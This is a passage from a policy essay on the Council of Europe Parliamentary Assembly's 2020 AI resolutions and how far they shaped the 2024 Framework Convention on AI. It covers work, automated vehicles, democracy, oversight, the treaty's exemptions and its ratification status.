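The Committee of Ministers took until April 2022 to reply. In the text published by PACE, it said that healthcare issues "as such" fell outside CAHAI's mandate. This is a strange answer, because the Assembly had asked for new instructions to CAHAI, with an emphasis on the right to health. The Committee also warned that "disproportionately strict regulations" would put Europeans at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere. It encouraged states to give "due consideration" to the Assembly's proposals on validation, screening and liability.

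AgenSIR's *Council of Europe* describes a later report that Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford wrote for the biomedicine committee on how AI affects the relationship between doctors and patients. CPME, which represents Europe's national medical associations, welcomed the committee's work on this subject in its *Report on the impact of AI on the ‘patient-doctor’ relationship* (2024). The steering committee published a general guide, the *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, in April 2026. None of these documents can require a hospital to have a doctor check an AI system's decisions.

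### Work

Stefan Schennach's report for PACE cites very different estimates of how many jobs AI might eliminate. Some studies suggested that it could replace up to 47% of American workers and 35% of British workers within about 20 years. The OECD considered only about 14% of jobs in its member countries highly automatable, and expected another 32% to change substantially. The International Labour Organization had so far seen little hard evidence of a net loss. The estimates differ partly because a machine can take over some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. Schennach thought governments should prepare despite the uncertainty.

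AI was also already helping to decide who gets a job. In Resolution 2345, PACE agrees with the European Commission's expert group that AI used for recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, should always count as "high risk". Stricter rules would then apply in every industry, and nobody would first have to prove that a particular system was dangerous. In Austria, Schennach's own country, employment agencies had started using algorithms, but civil society groups, employers and unions did not trust them to judge people's potential or their motivation to work.

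The Assembly wanted developers to notify users whenever they are in contact with AI. Employers might have been better placed to do this, since a developer will often not know who is applying for a job or which workers a company is monitoring. For workplace surveillance, the Assembly asked for special precautions on consent and privacy rather than a ban. Consent is a weak protection at work, because people who need their wages may not feel able to refuse. The Assembly had complained that workers could neither refuse such systems nor challenge their decisions, but it did not demand a general right to do either.

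The Assembly asked states to study a permanently guaranteed basic income, which it had already supported in 2018, and to examine a "robot tax" on automation along with carbon taxes. It hoped that such taxes would soften the effects of automation on workers and encourage companies to save resources instead of labour. A company that pays tax on wages but not on machines has an extra reason to replace people, and a robot tax would reduce that incentive.

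The tax would require governments to decide what counts as a robot, which is difficult when the "robot" may be a piece of office software. A badly designed tax would also fall on useful technology and might discourage it. Schennach's report, for example, cites research suggesting that AI could help low-skilled workers do their jobs faster and with fewer mistakes. The Assembly only wanted states to examine the idea, which seems about right given how little anyone knew about the effect on jobs.

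In its June 2021 reply, the Committee of Ministers accepted that AI might increase unemployment and lower wages in some sectors. It referred the Assembly to CAHAI's work and to the revised European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's treaty on social rights. It did not discuss a basic income or a robot tax, but the Assembly had addressed those requests to the member states.

The Committee also mentioned its March 2021 declaration on automated decisions about social benefits. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee of Ministers adopts declaration on AI-enabled social services*, the declaration calls for human oversight to prevent or limit mistakes in granting and withdrawing benefits. The high-risk label has had more success in the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 applies it to recruitment systems. The Assembly took the idea from the EU, so the Act is little evidence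 of the Assembly's influence.

### Vehicles and the responsibility gap

Engineers divide automated driving into six levels, from 0 (a human does everything) to 5 (the car never needs a human). Ziya Altunyaldiz's report for PACE is mainly about levels 3 and 4. A level 3 car drives itself some of the time but may prompt the driver to take over, while a level 4 car can cope even if the driver does not respond. Of the two, only level 3 cars were available to the public in 2020.

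In a hypothetical case, a level 4 car is driving itself when it fails to recognise a cyclist and kills her. The law allowed the man in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", to stop watching the road. The manufacturer built the car to an approved design, and it met all the regulations.

The police have nobody to charge. Criminal law in Europe generally requires a guilty mind or at least negligence, but both the man and the manufacturer followed the rules. The software made the fatal mistake, and criminal law does not apply to software. The Assembly calls this a "responsibility gap".

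The problem with a level 3 car is the handover, because the car might prompt the driver to take over just before a crash, and a court would have to decide whether he had enough time. Altunyaldiz mentioned a UN rule for one kind of automated steering that says the driver must be able to gain control within four seconds. A car going 100 kilometres an hour travels about 110 metres in that time. Altunyaldiz wanted the law to define precisely when the human is responsible, based on international principles.

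A real case suggests that blame may also fall on the person closest to the accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. The car had detected the pedestrian, but its emergency braking system had been switched off. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the backup driver still faced possible charges when Altunyaldiz wrote his report.

He described two ways of filling the gap. One is to make the AI system a legal person, as companies are, so that a court could convict it. The Law Commission in the United Kingdom proposed the other, in which the police would refer such cases to a regulator. The regulator could then penalise the company that had submitted the system for approval, usually the manufacturer. The second idea looks more practical, because prison would not deter a car and a company would have to pay any fine for it.

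The cyclist's family also needs compensation. Under the usual civil rules, they would have to show that a road user was at fault, and the man in the car has a good defence. They could sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, but would normally have to prove that a technical fault caused the crash, which is very difficult with such a complex system. Even then, the manufacturer might escape liability if nobody could have known about the defect when the car went on sale.

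Strict liability avoids these obstacles. The owner or user is liable even without fault, and in practice the insurer pays. Insurance spreads the cost among many owners, so it does not fall entirely on someone who had no control over the car, and Altunyaldiz suggested that manufacturers could contribute too. The alternative is to leave the cost with the family, who had even less control. In Resolution 2346, PACE says only that the problem "may require" new approaches such as strict liability. Altunyaldiz thought the right system depended on the level of automation, and praised a 2018 British law that sets out when owners and insurers are liable.

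Altunyaldiz also asked whether the right to life might oblige states to ban human driving once automated cars are much safer than human drivers. The Assembly left this question out of its resolution.

The Council of Europe's crime committee had been studying how criminal law should apply to automated vehicles since 2018. In November 2020, weeks after the Assembly's vote, it decided to have a working group draft an instrument on harm caused by these vehicles, according to the Committee of Ministers' reply of June 2021, published by PACE. When they replied, the ministers had not yet decided what to do with the proposal and planned to consider it with their next budget.

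The Assembly's most unusual request was for GRVA, the UN working party that prepares technical rules for automated vehicles, to carry out a human rights impact assessment as part of that work. GRVA was a sensible body to ask because such rules can influence a car's design before anyone drives it, but the Assembly has no authority over a UN body. The Council of Europe (2020) passed on the request in a document dated 27 October, five days after the vote.

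GRVA discussed the Council of Europe's request in May 2021, using UNECE's *Background note on Human Rights and responses to Council of Europe AV request*, and asked its secretariat to prepare a response. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the working party agreed to collect existing material on automated vehicles and human rights, and discussed sharing a compendium of it with the Assembly. An assessment would have gone much further and examined how GRVA's own planned rules might affect people's rights. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that GRVA's workshops were discussing guidance for new UN rules on automated driving in early 2026. There is still no sign that GRVA has carried out the assessment.

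## The call for a binding treaty and what came of it

The Italian member Deborah Bergamini made the fullest case for a treaty in her report on democracy. Most of the other rapporteurs wrote about what AI could do to individuals, such as suspects, patients or jobseekers. Bergamini was more concerned about elections, public debate and the companies that own the technology.

### The argument for binding rules

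In her report for PACE, Bergamini looked at the algorithms that choose what people see online. She was more troubled by platforms promoting some posts over others than by their failure to delete posts, which had drawn most of the criticism of social media. Platforms earn more when users stay longer, so she assumed their algorithms would spread a false story if it held people's attention. Facebook's own researchers had concluded that 64% of all cases of people joining extremist groups on the platform were due to its recommendation tools.

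Political campaigns can use the same kind of data. AI can profile a voter's personality and habits, and a campaign can then send the message most likely to win that voter over or turn them against an opponent. Bergamini's evidence on this point was weaker. Her main example was Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm accused of helping Donald Trump win the 2016 US presidential election, and she described the interference as alleged. She gave no estimate of how many votes such methods change.

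Surveillance can damage democracy even if the authorities never arrest anyone. People may stay away from a demonstration if cameras can identify everyone in the crowd. They may also avoid certain websites if they think their visits could later count against them in an employer's software.

A few companies own the algorithms and much of the data. They put their shareholders first, yet they influence what the public discusses, and governments work with them on public order, intelligence and border control. Many companies had published ethical principles, which Bergamini thought useful because outsiders could judge a company by them, but no outsider could enforce them. Google set up an independent ethics board in 2019 and closed it less than two weeks later, after a controversy over its members. In Resolution 2341, PACE calls voluntary principles "inadequate and insufficient" because they do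 not necessarily lead to democratic oversight.

This is an argument for laws, but not yet for a treaty. PACE gives its clearest reason for acting internationally in the policing recommendation, which warns that differing national standards may lead to "ethics shopping". A company that finds one country's rules too strict could develop or use its system somewhere more permissive. Under a purely European treaty, companies could still do this outside Europe, so it made sense for the Assembly to want a treaty that other countries could join.

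Bergamini also gave a reason to act quickly. According to the minutes published by PACE, she said that governments had been unprepared for the internet 25 years earlier. By the time they intervened, she said, it was often too late, and people had already given up control of their personal data to companies such as Facebook and Amazon.

### What the Assembly wanted in the treaty

Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2341 is the Assembly's list of contents for the treaty. The treaty should:

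- guarantee that people design, develop and operate AI in line with the organisation's existing standards;
- make states respect the five common ethical principles;
- promote uses of AI that help democracy, for example by making governments more accountable or helping citizens to take part;
- prevent or limit uses that harm democracy, such as interference in elections, manipulation of voters and the spread of propaganda;
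- limit the use of AI by states and companies to control people;
- protect democracy from the concentration of data and power in a few large companies, and put those companies under democratic oversight.

In paragraph 15 the Assembly added an "independent and proactive oversight mechanism" with technical, legal and ethical expertise. Bergamini wanted it to be independent because most states would otherwise overlook violations by powerful companies whose technology they needed. She wanted it to act in advance because large companies can usually afford a fine, and because the damage is hard to undo once a harmful system is in use. The Assembly did not specify whether this body should be national or international, or whether it could stop a company from releasing a system.

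In Recommendation 2181, PACE also wants the treaty to apply to everyone involved with AI.

Parts of the list would be hard to turn into law. Paragraph 14, for example, includes "contributing to rising populism" among the harms, and a government could easily use a rule against that to silence legitimate opponents. The resolution also has separate measures for social media, including giving users more control over the algorithms that shape what they see.

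Two members raised objections in the debate. Kozhin thought paragraph 14 was so detailed that it interfered with CAHAI's mandate, and proposed deleting it. Bergamini replied that she only wanted to give political direction, not to restrict CAHAI. The paragraph stayed in. Her answer was convincing because the Assembly had no power to bind CAHAI.

Sir Roger Gale agreed that a convention was necessary but warned strongly against a "one-size-fits-all approach" for 47 countries with different cultures. He recalled that when he first appeared at the Assembly in 1987, an early version of a convention on cross-border broadcasting was a "ridiculous piece of work" for this reason. He also expected some "quasi-totalitarian" member states to try to weaken the report so that they could keep interfering in other countries' elections. His two warnings are in tension, because a treaty that allows for national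 differences also makes it easier for governments to do little.

### From the vote to the treaty

In December 2020, less than two months after the Assembly's vote, CAHAI agreed its feasibility study on options for an international legal response.

The governments made their main political decision in Hamburg on 21 May 2021, when the Committee of Ministers gave priority to a legal framework for AI. The Committee asked its deputies to focus on a possible binding instrument covering AI in general, and it wanted negotiations to begin by May 2022. Other instruments, binding or not, could deal with particular sectors.

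The Committee's reply to Recommendation 2181, adopted on 7 July 2021 and published by PACE, mostly quotes this decision. The Assembly therefore got the support it had asked for. But the Committee did not discuss the contents of paragraphs 14 and 15, and it added that the framework should be "conducive to innovation", a condition that is not in the Assembly's resolution.

CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then drafted the treaty. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel. The European Union also negotiated, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

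The Assembly also had a representative, the Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, but she could not attend the most important meetings. Ævarsdóttir (2024) explains in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that only countries that might join the treaty could take part in the drafting group. That group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on what the treaty would cover, so late that the full committee had no time to analyse them properly.

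CAI submitted its draft on 15 March 2024. Five days later, the Committee of Ministers asked the Assembly to give its opinion as soon as possible, so the Assembly had to use its urgent procedure in April. Ævarsdóttir's committee welcomed the draft and was satisfied that it reflected most of the principles from 2020. It also proposed eleven amendments, including ones to narrow the exemption for national security, protect whistleblowers, add a reference to free and fair elections, and give parliaments a role in checking how states apply the treaty.

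The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. None of the eleven amendments appears in the convention's articles. By April, changing the text would have meant reopening a deal among dozens of governments, so the Assembly probably received the draft too late to change much.

### How the treaty compares with the Assembly's list

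The general principles in the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) are close to what the Assembly wanted. States must ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, and separate articles cover transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. The treaty applies to the whole life of an AI system, although it mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. The larger differences concern private companies, national security, democracy and oversight.

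**Private companies.** The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each state choose between applying the treaty's main obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations and Ukraine to take other measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl). The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

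Suppose a private firm uses AI to send voters false messages based on their personal fears. If the treaty were in force for both Norway and Ukraine, Norway would have to apply the treaty's rules on democratic debate, risk assessment and complaints to the firm. Ukraine would also have to deal with the risk but could decide how. The firm might find one country much easier to work in, which is the "ethics shopping" that the Assembly wanted to prevent.

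The Assembly got almost nothing on one of its main concerns, the concentration of power in large companies. The treaty has no article on the subject and does not put these companies under democratic oversight. The explanatory report states that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

The Assembly wanted to limit how states use AI to control people. In the treaty's preamble, the signatories oppose unlawful surveillance and censorship, but Article 3 exempts activities "related to the protection of" national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

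Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to allow restrictions only where activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence. For example, a government that used facial recognition to identify people at a protest could argue under the adopted text that the surveillance was related to national security, but under the amendment it would also have had to show that the surveillance was necessary.

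States must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The committee proposed a firmer duty to set up mechanisms for such bans. Even the duty to assess goes further than the Assembly did in 2020, when its policing resolution contained no bans.

Article 5 of the treaty is the nearest equivalent to the Assembly's demands on elections and manipulation. States must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and ability to form opinions freely. The article does not mention elections, targeted messages or propaganda. Leaving out the Assembly's reference to populism was sensible, but mentioning elections would have done no harm. The treaty also has no specific provisions on using AI to improve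 democracy, an omission that Ævarsdóttir's committee called a missed opportunity.

The treaty is more detailed on remedies than the Assembly's list, which only mentions their availability. Article 14 requires states to ensure that records exist of systems that could significantly affect human rights. Where appropriate, the people affected should receive enough information to challenge a decision, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds that people should normally know when they are dealing with a machine. The Assembly had also called for human responsibility for decisions, but the treaty does not give people a right to human review of a decision. Ævarsdóttir's committee tried unsuccessfully to add a reference to human review.

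The treaty requires each state to have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. This meets much of paragraph 15. States must also assess risks throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, require tests before its first use, so some checks should happen in advance, as Bergamini wanted. But the treaty does not list the oversight body's powers, and the committee's proposal to include investigations and complaints among them failed.

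The treaty's only international oversight body is the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the states that have joined. According to the Council of Europe, it will determine how far states are carrying out the treaty. States must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that. It can make recommendations and hold public hearings, but cannot impose penalties. Bergamini had warned that states would overlook violations by companies they depended on, and the Conference relies on states to judge each other's compliance.

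### Criticism and the case for flexibility

Ævarsdóttir's committee called the separate rules for private companies "a significant loophole". Many AI systems come from companies, and human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private parties. CAHAI and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had also wanted the treaty to cover companies properly.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a network of policy experts and human rights advocates, shared this concern. Its *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* highlights the Assembly's call for all member states to apply the treaty fully to private companies. CAIDP knew the negotiations well because its founder took part in both CAHAI and CAI, according to the author's note to Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. SecurityWeek's *The AI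 Convention* was more resigned, calling the treaty's aims laudable and its exemptions the usual result of having to satisfy many countries.

The negotiators' reasons are in the explanatory report, which helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. They wanted flexibility because the countries had different legal systems and people use AI in many ways. Many articles therefore require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws are good enough may not need new ones. The negotiators did not intend to create new human rights, which also rules out using the treaty to introduce the neurorights discussed in the afternoon debate.

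These are good reasons for general wording but less convincing as reasons to treat companies differently, because the treaty could have required the same results for companies and public authorities while letting each state choose its methods. The explanatory report includes "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation" among the measures a state might use, although the Assembly had wanted a treaty because it thought self-regulation was not enough.

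The convention allows for national differences, as Gale had wanted. Ævarsdóttir's committee accepted that a treaty with worldwide reach had to be general, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would strengthen it over time. The committee also expected further instruments to add details for particular sectors.

### How much influence the Assembly had

CAHAI had been at work for almost a year before the October debates, so the Assembly did not start the process. The Hamburg decision came seven months after the debates and matched the Assembly's main request, but the Committee of Ministers did not say it had acted because of the Assembly.

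There is good evidence that the Assembly's texts reached the people working on the treaty. In replies published by PACE and dated autumn 2021, the Committee of Ministers reported sending the Assembly's recommendations on policing and discrimination to CAHAI for information and possible comments. The explanatory report lists documents that the negotiators took into account, and a footnote names all thirteen of the October texts.

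However, the footnote does not link any article to a particular text. The same list includes documents from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU, and several of the Assembly's principles were already common in such documents. The treaty's definition of AI comes from the OECD. In March 2024 the secretary to the Committee of Ministers thanked the Assembly for its "initiatives and constructive role" in a letter published by PACE, but polite thanks in a letter requesting an opinion are weak evidence of influence.

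The rules on private companies are better evidence of how much influence the Assembly had. It made its position clear in 2020, had allies inside the Council of Europe and sent a representative to the negotiations, but the governments still chose weaker rules than it wanted. The Assembly probably strengthened the political case for a treaty but had little say over the terms on which governments disagreed.

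### Signatures and ratifications

The convention had ten signatories on the first day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leblanc's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* reports that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, hoped ratifications would follow quickly. A signature shows that a government supports a treaty, while ratification makes it legally binding once it is in force.

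The treaty now has 21 signatories, most recently Albania, which signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified it, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Dutch database still showed no other ratification in late October, and the Council of Europe Treaty Office's list of latest actions did not include the treaty in early December.

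Fifteen of the organisation's 46 member states have signed the treaty. There were 47 members in 2020, but Russia left in 2022. None of the 27 EU countries has signed individually, but the EU's ratification covers their territory within the limits of the EU's powers. The other four that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey, which is the home country of two of the seven rapporteurs.

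The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, as it is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, and the treaty would enter into force at least three months later. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.
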